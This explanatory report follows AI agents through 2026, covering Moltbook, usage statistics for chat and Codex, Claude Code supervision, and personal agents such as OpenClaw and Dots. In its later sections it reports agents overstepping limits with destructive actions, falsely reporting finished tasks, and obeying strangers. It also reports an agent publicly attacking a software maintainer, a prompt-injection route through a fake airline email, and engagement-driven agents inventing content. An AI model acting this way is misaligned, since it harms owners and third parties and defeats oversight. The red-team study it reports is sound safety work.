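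Li then traced six popular themes to their earliest posts, and none came from an agent that posted at clearly regular intervals. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the middle group, but such posts became seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Li takes this as a sign that people had been driving these posts. Phrases such as "my human" came from the site's instructions to agents, which suggested them.

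This method could mistake an agent acting alone for a human-influenced one, because an agent that wakes on schedule may often decide not to post, which would make its timing irregular. Li's main check on the method is the shutdown, but Li writes in one passage that the human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the regular ones did. The percentages are therefore rough, though timing isn't the only evidence of human involvement in some famous posts.

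People seem to have written some of the posts on Moltbook and prompted others, while many agents posted on their own within limits that their owners had set. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes Cobus Greyling, of the agent company Kore.ai, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That is true of setting up an agent but too strong for individual posts. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have plausibly controlled each interaction.

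### Why a post about freedom is weak evidence of an aim

If an agent's account on Moltbook posts that the agent longs to be free of its owner, a person may have written the post or told the agent to write it, or the owner may have given the agent a rebellious character. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so the agent works more like a programmable persona than an independent actor.

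An agent with no such instructions could still produce the post. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that want to escape. A forum where AIs talk to one another is an obvious setting for such a story, especially when other agents' similar posts have already received upvotes.

A post about wanting freedom is evidence that an agent wants it only to the extent that agents with that aim are more likely to write such a post than agents without it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the agents that wanted freedom would write one, and so would 40% of those that didn't. The post would then multiply the odds that the agent wants freedom by only 1.25 (50/40), raising odds of 1 to 100, for example, to 1.25 to 100. Silence is also weak evidence that an agent lacks the aim, because an agent that wanted freedom might have good reason to hide it.

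Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests looking at causes and effects instead of asking whether an agent "really" cares about what it writes. If an agent complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site, an observer can check whether it has been doing any such work and what it does next. An agent that posts about freedom and then goes back to sorting its owner's email has given little sign of wanting to leave. Actions have larger effects than posts, as when an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a software maintainer, but they too can come from instructions. Researchers can better distinguish a model's own aims from its instructions in controlled tests, where they know what instructions it received.

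### Improving a post and maximising engagement

A consultant who wants more readers can draft a LinkedIn post, ask an AI assistant to refine it and choose which changes to keep. A week later, the consultant can look at the reactions and decide what to write next.

An agent told to maximise engagement could do all of this itself, using the numbers from each post to plan the next. It might soon find that longer posts with fewer links do better, even if nobody told it about the LinkedIn findings. It might also find less welcome methods, such as inventing ideas. In the experiment by Joos and colleagues, the request that raised readers' ratings most included an instruction to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers couldn't check the invented idea, but they rated those posts as more trustworthy and more transparent. A consultant who reads the draft can delete the invented idea, but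 an agent that judges posts only by engagement has a reason to keep it, unless its instructions or training rule that out.

Moltbook gives some hints of what chasing a score looks like, though none is a proper trial. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the self-descriptions of the network's most central agents. One description was "speedrunning Moltbook karma", meaning the agent was trying to collect points from votes as fast as possible. The description doesn't show whether the owner set that goal or how the agent pursued it. Wiz found another agent, KingMolt, with 502,223 karma points but only 18 followers, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a large audience.

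Four other accounts produced nearly a third of all comments in Li's early data, almost all of them on one day. They usually commented on new posts within minutes, which would have made their comments easy to see. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and Li concludes that one person was running the accounts with scripts. If so, the campaign needed only a person who wanted attention and a site without effective limits, not an AI with its own aims.

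| | A person improving posts with AI | An agent told to maximise engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The person, for each post | The owner once, then the agent on a schedule or in response to replies |
| How long does it run unchecked? | One reply | Until the owner looks or a limit stops it |
| What can it change? | Nothing outside the chat | Posts, comments, votes and messages on the account, plus anything else its tools reach |
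| How wide is the goal? | One post | One measure of success, but with no end date and many possible means |
| Where did the goal come from? | The person | The owner, with the platform's counts defining success |

The goal of increasing engagement is more specific than "grow the company's influence", because engagement is easier to measure. But it also has no natural stopping point, and a customer's question and an angry correction count equally as comments. An owner who cares about the difference has to write it into the instructions or review the posts before they go out.

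## Office work and coding: from chat to delegated tasks

At work, people mostly use chatbots to produce and improve text. Programmers were the first large group to hand whole tasks to agents, and some of their colleagues in sales, law and marketing have begun to do the same. Usage records show this change in detail, but nearly all of them come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the products and choose which figures to publish.

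### What people ask chatbots to do at work

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the best baseline for chat. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. To protect privacy, no researcher read the messages. A language model sorted them by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. The sample covers only individual plans, so it excludes use through an employer's business account.

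Work messages more than tripled in a year, from about 213 million to 716 million a day. Personal use grew faster, so work's share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%. Writing was the most common kind of work request, at about 40%, followed by practical guidance at 24% and technical help at about 10%.

About two-thirds of all writing requests, at work or elsewhere, were for ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarise text the user supplied. Someone who pastes in a blunt email and asks for a more formal version has already decided whom to write to and what to tell them, and the assistant changes the wording.

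The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" meant seeking information or advice, "doing" meant requesting a piece of output, and "expressing" meant neither. Of work messages, 56% were doing, 35% asking and 9% expressing. The study's examples of doing, such as rewriting an email and drafting a report, are ordinary assistant work rather than delegation.

More recent figures suggest that this pattern has lasted. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that they are more than twice as likely to ask it to carry out a task at work as outside work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (August 2026) covers the business accounts that the 2025 study left out, and writing is the most common use there too. In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, a fifth of work conversations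 produced a document or report, the most common result. Another 9% produced an explanation, 7% a draft email and 6% an analysis or summary.

### An experiment with email and meetings

Usage records show what people request, but not whether AI changes their working day. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested this with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. They randomly chose which of them received a generative AI tool inside the software they already used for email, meetings and writing. Otherwise, keen workers might have adopted the tool first, and their habits could have been mistaken for its effects.

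About 80% of the workers with access used the tool. In the second half of the six-month experiment, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. If access made no difference to the other 20%, the average reduction in email time across everyone with access was about 1.6 hours a week (0.8 × 2).

The researchers detected no change in how many tasks people did or in the mix of tasks. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), suggests this is because workers changed what they could on their own, such as how they handled email, but not what required coordination with others. Their time in meetings did not change significantly. A chatbot that drafts replies faster can therefore save an employee time without changing the job much.

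### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau provides a check on the companies' figures. Every two weeks it sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. In the survey covering 19 October to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American businesses with employees reported using AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% a year earlier. These figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Bureau's results.

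The Bureau changed its question during that year. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that after an executive order the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The result dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% when the wording changed, then rose again, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many businesses. An earlier change had a much larger effect. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so older figures aren't comparable.

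Other sources give much higher numbers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, but that figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a payments company, who may not be representative of American businesses. Willison calculated from the Census data that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI. The national figure is lower because most businesses are small.

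Adoption can also be shallow. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. None of these headline figures separates chat from agents, so a firm counts as an AI user whether one employee asks a chatbot about a spreadsheet formula or its engineers run fifty agents overnight.

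### Codex: few users, many tokens

Codex began as a programming agent, but people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in three groups: people with individual accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the others were its paid contractors.

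The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, to about five million, according to The Next Web. These are the shares for the four weeks to 11 June 2026:

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

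Both columns compare Codex with ChatGPT alone. The first counts people, so someone who opened Codex once counts as much as someone who ran it all day. The second counts the tokens the models wrote. For an agent, these include every tool call and the files it creates.

A short calculation shows how large the difference is. If exactly 1% of individual users had used Codex, that 1% would have produced 16.5% of the group's tokens there, while the whole group produced the other 83.5% on ChatGPT. For each Codex user, output on Codex would be about 20 times the group's average output on ChatGPT:

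```
(16.5 / 1) / (83.5 / 100) ≈ 20
```

The real share of users is below 1%, so the real ratio is higher. The same calculation for organisational users gives about 10.

The gap also appears within a single profession. In the organisations where Johnston and colleagues had good data on job titles, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens on Codex, but engineers as a group produced 88.3% of theirs on it. Suppose a team has four engineers. Three use only ChatGPT and produce 10,000 tokens each, and the fourth uses only Codex and produces 220,000. The average engineer's Codex share is 25% (three shares of zero and one of 100%), but the team's share is 220,000 out of 250,000, or 88%.

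The lower figure describes the typical engineer, who may not have tried Codex at all, while the higher one describes where most of the model's output is going. OpenAI's report on its business customers leads with a figure of the second kind, Codex's 64% share of their tokens in June. That share doesn't show that most of their employees had switched to agents.

Tokens don't measure useful work either. An agent that rewrites a file three times produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time, and OpenAI acknowledges that a short answer can be highly valuable while a long one may add little. Not all Codex use is agentic. In one week in June, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one tool. By that rough test, about two-fifths of Codex turns were just conversation.

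### Spread beyond programming

People still use chat and agents for different kinds of work. OpenAI's business customers use ChatGPT most for writing, while nearly 75% of their messages to agents are about coding or running software systems or other agents. Recruiters, salespeople and communications staff each devote between a quarter and a third of their agent messages to running systems and agents, so moving from chat to agents seems to change what they use AI for as well as how they use it.

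Agent use is growing fastest outside engineering, but from a very low base. Between February and the August report, the number of weekly Codex users in legal jobs at these companies grew 108-fold, compared with fivefold among engineers. In June, the average legal worker in Johnston and colleagues' sample of organisations produced only 1.9% of their tokens on Codex.

Office workers can take up AI agents quickly, as OpenAI's own staff did. In January 2026 the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex, its coding agent. By early April Codex produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and sets no limit on how much AI its staff can use. It also helped that their colleagues build Codex. Customers can use Codex too, but far fewer of their employees do. Johnston and colleagues infer that adoption depends heavily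 on context, such as access to the right files, managers' expectations and a way to review the results.

### Larger tasks and several agents at once

People are also giving Codex bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

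These estimates cover a 0.1% sample of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A user counts after just one large request in a month, so part of the rise could come from people sending more requests. The figures also don't show whether Codex did the work successfully. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the time thresholds "directional rather than exact".

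People tend to hand over the largest piece of work first, then read the result and ask for corrections, so delegation often ends in something like an ordinary chat. The first turn of a Codex conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour.

An agent that needs twenty minutes for a task leaves its user free to start another, but most people outside OpenAI don't. In a week in June, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users never had two agents working at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. The median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents ran for a combined total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Nobody can follow every step of that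 much work, so people who delegate this way have to judge most of it by its results.

Heavy users also save instructions for reuse. In Codex, these are called skills, and they might include a team's writing rules or the procedure for a monthly report. Between 1 March and 11 June 2026, the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. A request that uses a skill can be very short, because much of the detail is already in the skill, which a colleague may have written months earlier.

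### A blog post in thirteen rounds or one prompt

The Economic Index compares the two ways of working. When people used Claude's chat window or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Anthropic describes the requests as similar.

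Suppose the marketing manager at a garden shed company wants a post about a new shed. In a chat, the manager might ask Claude for five ideas, pick one, reject the first opening, add a customer's story, ask for a shorter middle section and object to the word "revolutionary". By the thirteenth round, the manager has made most of the important choices, although Claude has written nearly every sentence.

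In Claude Code the manager might write, "Read the product notes in this folder and write a 700-word post in the style of our last five." The agent opens the notes and the old posts, picks an angle, writes a draft, checks its length and saves the file. The post needs the same decisions as before, but now the agent makes them. The manager can still reject or rewrite the draft, but may not notice that a better customer story was available.

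Anthropic scores how much decision-making people leave to Claude on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people leaving more decisions to Claude for the same kinds of output, and the rest comes from a different mix of outputs.

Claude Code users run the most capable models far more often, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Among conversations that used the mid-range model Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision, but the users may also differ, since programmers who are used to handing tasks to software may write fuller instructions. Grouping Cowork with chat also blurs the comparison, because Cowork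 is an agent. And even when a session has only one prompt, someone may have edited the post afterwards in another program.

### How people supervise Claude Code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the February Anthropic study behind the earlier finding about lengthening turns, found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The growth was in the longest turns, where the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling somewhat.

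Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn with no more supervision. Turn length measures how long the machine runs, whereas the research group METR's task-length estimates measure how long a job would take a person.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

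Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That would explain why both numbers rise, since a user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but in the other 91% of turns, users may or may not have been watching.

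Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

In August 2026, after the study, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for most individual and small-team plans. An automated check replaced approval of each action, letting apparently safe actions go ahead and blocking risky ones. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

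Most of the actions were probably routine, so a 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people examine a plan more closely than a single command, or at least find more to disagree with. Under the new default, another model does much of the step-by-step checking, and a person may see only the plan and the result.

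### A million tool calls

Other companies build their own agents on Claude, and Anthropic sees only part of what these agents do. For the February study, it sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which developers' software uses to send requests to Claude. Claude judged each call from its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

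A share of 0.8% sounds tiny, but the sample is large:

```
998,481 × 0.008 ≈ 8,000 apparently irreversible actions
998,481 × 0.27  ≈ 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement
```

An irreversible action can be harmless, such as sending an email to confirm a delivery date. The published percentages don't show how many of the 8,000 actions happened without human involvement. If human involvement were equally common for all kinds of action, about 2,200 would have happened without it. Companies that require approval before anything irreversible would lower that number, and customer-service agents that send emails all day would raise it.

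At this rate, agents take one irreversible action for every 125 tool calls. If the number of calls grew tenfold and nothing else changed, a sample covering the same fraction of traffic would contain about 80,000 irreversible actions. If developers halved the rate, there would still be 40,000, and to keep the number at 8,000 they would have to cut the rate to 0.08%. A company that approves irreversible actions by hand would therefore need more reviewers as its agents did more work, even if the agents became much more cautious.

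The share of actions that nobody can take back might also rise as agents spread into sales and finance. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, and sampling individual calls gives extra weight to long programming jobs with many file edits, which programmers can usually undo. Agents in sales or finance, by contrast, send messages or move money as part of their normal work.

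Human involvement also appeared to fall as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

### What a model can misjudge

All these percentages depend on Claude's judgment of other Claude sessions. Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement, but sometimes detected involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for example when an agent is moderating comments. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer may later review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

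Estimates of rare events are especially sensitive to classification errors. Suppose Claude recognised every irreversible action but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reversible ones. The true share would then be about 0.3%, or 3,000 actions in the sample. If it instead missed half of the irreversible actions but raised no false alarms, the true share would be 1.6%, or 16,000. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show that the figure of 8,000 could be far off even if Claude classified more than 99% of actions correctly.

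Some of the actions may not have happened. Developers test agents with pretend bank accounts and staged break-ins, and a tool call looks much the same in a test as in real use. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

OpenAI's studies have a similar weakness. Johnston and colleagues compared their classifier's labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier put more than 90% of the engineers in the developer group. This is a useful check on who uses Codex, but identifying a developer is much easier than estimating how many hours a request would take a person. The companies use models as classifiers partly for privacy, so that staff don't have to read customers' messages, but this also makes mistakes harder to find.

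### The five questions for chat and delegation

An office worker preparing a quarterly sales report could ask a chatbot for help with each part, or give an agent access to the sales data and ask it to write the whole report.

| | Chat | Delegated task |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The worker, with every message | The worker, once per task |
| How long does it run unchecked? | One reply | Often under a minute, sometimes most of an hour, and longer if nobody reads the result |
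| What can it change? | Usually nothing outside the chat | Files, code and any company systems that its tools reach |
| How wide is the goal? | One question or piece of text | One report, including the choice of data, method and layout |
| Where did the goal come from? | The worker | The worker, with details from saved instructions and the model's guesses |

The first three answers change the most. The goal becomes somewhat broader because the agent has to decide which figures matter and how to present them, but the task still ends when the report is finished.

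The usage data offer little evidence about independent aims because they measure how much an agent does without a person, and an agent can do a lot alone while working entirely for its user. In the February study, Claude rated the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, although the reminders serve whoever set up the agent. Agents that ran at regular intervals to check whether computer systems were working had one of the highest scores, 8.0, so some always-on agents were already in use by early 2026.

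## Personal agents that work without being asked

A language model produces nothing until some software sends it a prompt. In most of the office and coding work described so far, this happened when a person sent a message, and the agent stopped at the end of its turn. The personal agents that spread in 2026 run inside software that can also begin a turn on a timer or when something happens, such as an email arriving, so they can start work while their owners are asleep.

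OpenAI calls each of its new agents a dot. People normally open a conversation with an AI, direct it and decide when to come back, but they give a dot continuing responsibilities (Hoeijmakers, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots*). Hoeijmakers already used AI that could read documents and a calendar and automate recurring tasks, and at first struggled to see what was new, even after reading OpenAI's email about the agents several times. The distinction became clearer after a few days with a dot.

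### OpenClaw: text files and a timer

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released the program now called OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It ran on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out on the computer. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, within four days of taking the name OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. By early March it had more stars than any other software project there, and by late April over 360,000. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February.

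A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest rather than use. OpenClaw runs on machines its users control, so it's hard to count them. Counting the agents on Moltbook doesn't solve this, because one person can run many.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent's memory works. The model doesn't remember earlier conversations, so OpenClaw stores what the agent needs in ordinary text files. Some contain the agent's personality, operating instructions and facts about its owner, and OpenClaw adds these to the prompt on every turn. Others contain long-term notes and a daily log that the agent can search. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

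A timer supplies the initiative. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw starts a turn that engineers call a heartbeat:

```
every 30 minutes:
    send the model its instructions, memory and checklist
    if something needs attention:
        act on it or message the owner
    else:
        stay silent
```

That makes 48 heartbeats a day, and the owner sees nothing from a heartbeat when the agent finds nothing to do. OpenClaw can also run tasks at set times, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

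An OpenClaw agent running on a personal computer can by default reach every file, stored password and service on it. A cautious owner can put the agent on a separate computer and connect only certain services, perhaps with permission to read a calendar but not change it.

### Muse and Dots: the same idea for a mass market

Setting up OpenClaw takes some effort. In September 2026 two large companies began offering ready-made agents of this kind, starting with Meta's Muse. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that Meta launched it widely to its billions of users and that the app topped the download charts. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Some of them may have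 tried it once and left. Muse can use its owner's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026), and since late September it has also connected to tools for small businesses.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is shut. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with whatever ChatGPT already remembers about the user and then learns how they like to work. Users can connect it to more than 4,000 apps and message it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Between conversations, the dot runs scheduled checks and looks through the connected apps for ways to help.

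At first, individuals needed a Pro subscription, which started at $100 a month. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Dots use a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and credited more efficient models. In large organisations, an administrator had to switch Dots on at launch, but since 18 November they have been available unless an administrator opts out. More people can now have a dot, but the number who use one may be far smaller than the number who could.

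The step from a coding agent to a personal one was partly about making existing abilities easier to use. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's business products, said in an interview that people could use Codex to do much of what Dots do, but with more work, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника*. He recalled celebrating when his wife began leaving her computer on overnight so her agents could keep working.

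### What a dot may do alone

OpenAI's agent, called a dot, uses read-only tools for its unrequested background research, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. In the terms of Stein's study of agent tools, a dot has perception tools at this stage but no action tools. It can find an unpaid bill, but it can't pay it without moving to a stage with different rules.

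Users set many of those rules themselves. With Custom Rules, they can require approval for certain actions or block them. Users must approve purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet, and only they can change a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Users can watch and redirect work in progress, or pause the dot.

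| | OpenClaw | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A computer the owner controls | A cloud computer for each dot |
| What it remembers | Text files that the agent can edit | ChatGPT's memory and what it learns from feedback |
| What starts a turn | Messages, heartbeats and scheduled tasks | Messages, scheduled checks and background research |
| What it can reach | By default, everything on its computer | The apps the user connects |
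| When it must ask | Depends on the owner's settings | Before purchases and wherever the user's rules require it |

In OpenAI's examples, a dot finds a task and prepares it, and the user makes the final decision. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another example, which Reynar (2026) quotes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a dot detected that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he agreed.

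These examples come from OpenAI, which sells Dots, so they show what the company wants Dots to do rather than how often Dots do it well. A Dot could follow the same rules and still interrupt its user with ten useless refund ideas for every good one.

### A week of "keep my travel in order"

Suppose a sales manager has a trip to Lisbon the following week and tells a personal agent, "Keep my travel in order." The agent may read email and edit the calendar, but it must ask before it spends money or writes to anyone. A week might go like this:

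| Day | What starts the work | What the agent must infer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The manager's request | Whether "travel" includes trains, holidays and expense claims | Finds the Lisbon bookings and adds them to the calendar |
| Tuesday | An email moving the flight two hours earlier | Whether the manager can leave a morning meeting early | Corrects the calendar and suggests a later flight |
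| Wednesday | A scheduled price check | Whether saving €80 justifies a longer journey to the client | Describes a cheaper hotel and waits |
| Thursday | A meeting invitation that overlaps with the flight home | Whether the meeting or the flight matters more | Finds alternatives and asks |
| Friday | A scheduled check | Whether anything new deserves a message | Stays silent |
| Saturday | A cousin's invitation to a wedding abroad | Whether the manager wants to go | Looks up flights and offers a plan |
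| Sunday | The opening of online check-in | Whether the manager prefers an aisle seat | Checks in and picks a free seat |

The manager made one request, on Monday. On Tuesday and Thursday the agent reacted to events that affected an existing trip, as most people would expect from the instruction. On Wednesday it looked for an improvement nobody had asked for, although a cheaper hotel arguably falls within keeping travel in order. On Saturday it started a new task by turning a wedding invitation into a possible trip.

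The approval rule would prevent the agent from booking an unwanted flight to the wedding, but it gives the manager less control over the agent's other choices. On Tuesday the manager sees the one flight the agent suggested, not the ones it rejected. If the agent sends nothing on Friday, it could be because nothing happened or because the agent mistook a warning about a rail strike for an advertisement. Either way, the manager has nothing to approve, and may not learn of a strike until arriving at the station.

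Memory can make these guesses better or worse. If the manager turns down the cheaper hotel, the agent might record that the manager cares more about location than price. That would be useful if true. But if the manager refused only because a client was paying, the agent may choose badly for the next family holiday, and by then the manager may have forgotten the exchange the agent learned from.

The request also has no end point, unlike the London booking in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. A custom rule could set the manager's spending limit, but keeping travel in order is never finished. The agent stops only if somebody pauses it, withdraws the request or sets a review date.

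To be useful, an agent that handles travel also needs a risky combination of access. Li and colleagues describe what some people call the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in material from outsiders and can act on outside services. The travel agent does all three, because it needs the calendar, emails from airlines and a way to change bookings. An attacker could use prompt injection in a fake airline email to make it send out private data. Restricting the agent to reading during background research removes its ability to act on outside services, but it regains that ability whenever it has to make a change.

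### Two weeks of trying to break agents

Shapira and colleagues tested agents with this kind of access in early 2026. Of their six OpenClaw agents, four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, which ran around the clock and on which it could change files and run any command. The agents had email accounts and talked with people and one another on Discord, a chat service. Every agent had an owner, but other people could message it too.

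Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to make them fail. They impersonated people, tried to talk the agents into breaking rules and planted instructions in material the agents would read. *Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies of what went wrong, and the failures fall into a few broad kinds:

- Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, or gave them private information.
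- They took destructive or disproportionate actions, and some used up computing resources without limit.
- They accepted false identities and passed unsafe practices on to other agents.
- They reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

False reports from an always-on agent are especially damaging. A programmer watching an agent work may notice a failed command, but the owner of a personal agent often sees only its message that the job is complete. In one case, an agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its own email program. It could no longer use its email, and it hadn't reliably checked that the secret was gone.

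Some attacks failed. For example, agents refused to help forge an email and resisted one attempt at manipulation. The study doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one successful attack to demonstrate each. They also gave the agents unusually free access. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of what kinds of failure to look for than of how a dot behaves in December 2026.

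Shapira and colleagues assessed their agents on a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky, one of the researchers on the study. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a job alone. At level 3 it can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person before things go wrong. The agents in the study appeared to be at level 2. They could send emails and run commands, but in the researchers' judgement they lacked the self-knowledge to tell reliably when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

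The agents in the study also asked for instructions constantly. An agent could in principle have added its own next steps to the checklist it read at each heartbeat and worked through a long project that way. The agents rarely or never did this without explicit instructions, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. Yet even an agent that asks often may not ask at the right time. It can request guidance on a routine installation and then delete something important without asking.

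A person was involved at some point in most of the work that looked independent. Software faults explain some of the agents' lack of initiative. Heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people had to restart them. The researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through the study but still saw no self-directed projects of this kind.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In the same month, an OpenClaw agent outside any laboratory caused more alarm. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free programming library for drawing charts. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted every change to be the responsibility of a person who understood it. A post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website. Citing his record as a contributor, it accused him of hypocrisy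 and prejudice and claimed that he was protecting his own position. The agent later posted an apology.

Most of what is publicly known comes from Shambaugh's posts on his blog and from an anonymous person who later came forward as the agent's operator. According to the operator, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The operator had told it to blog about its work and to schedule reminders to look for projects and check for replies. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to answer them itself.

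The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. Its instructions encouraged strong opinions and included "Don't stand down", but they also prohibited treating people badly, so the agent wasn't simply instructed to behave this way.

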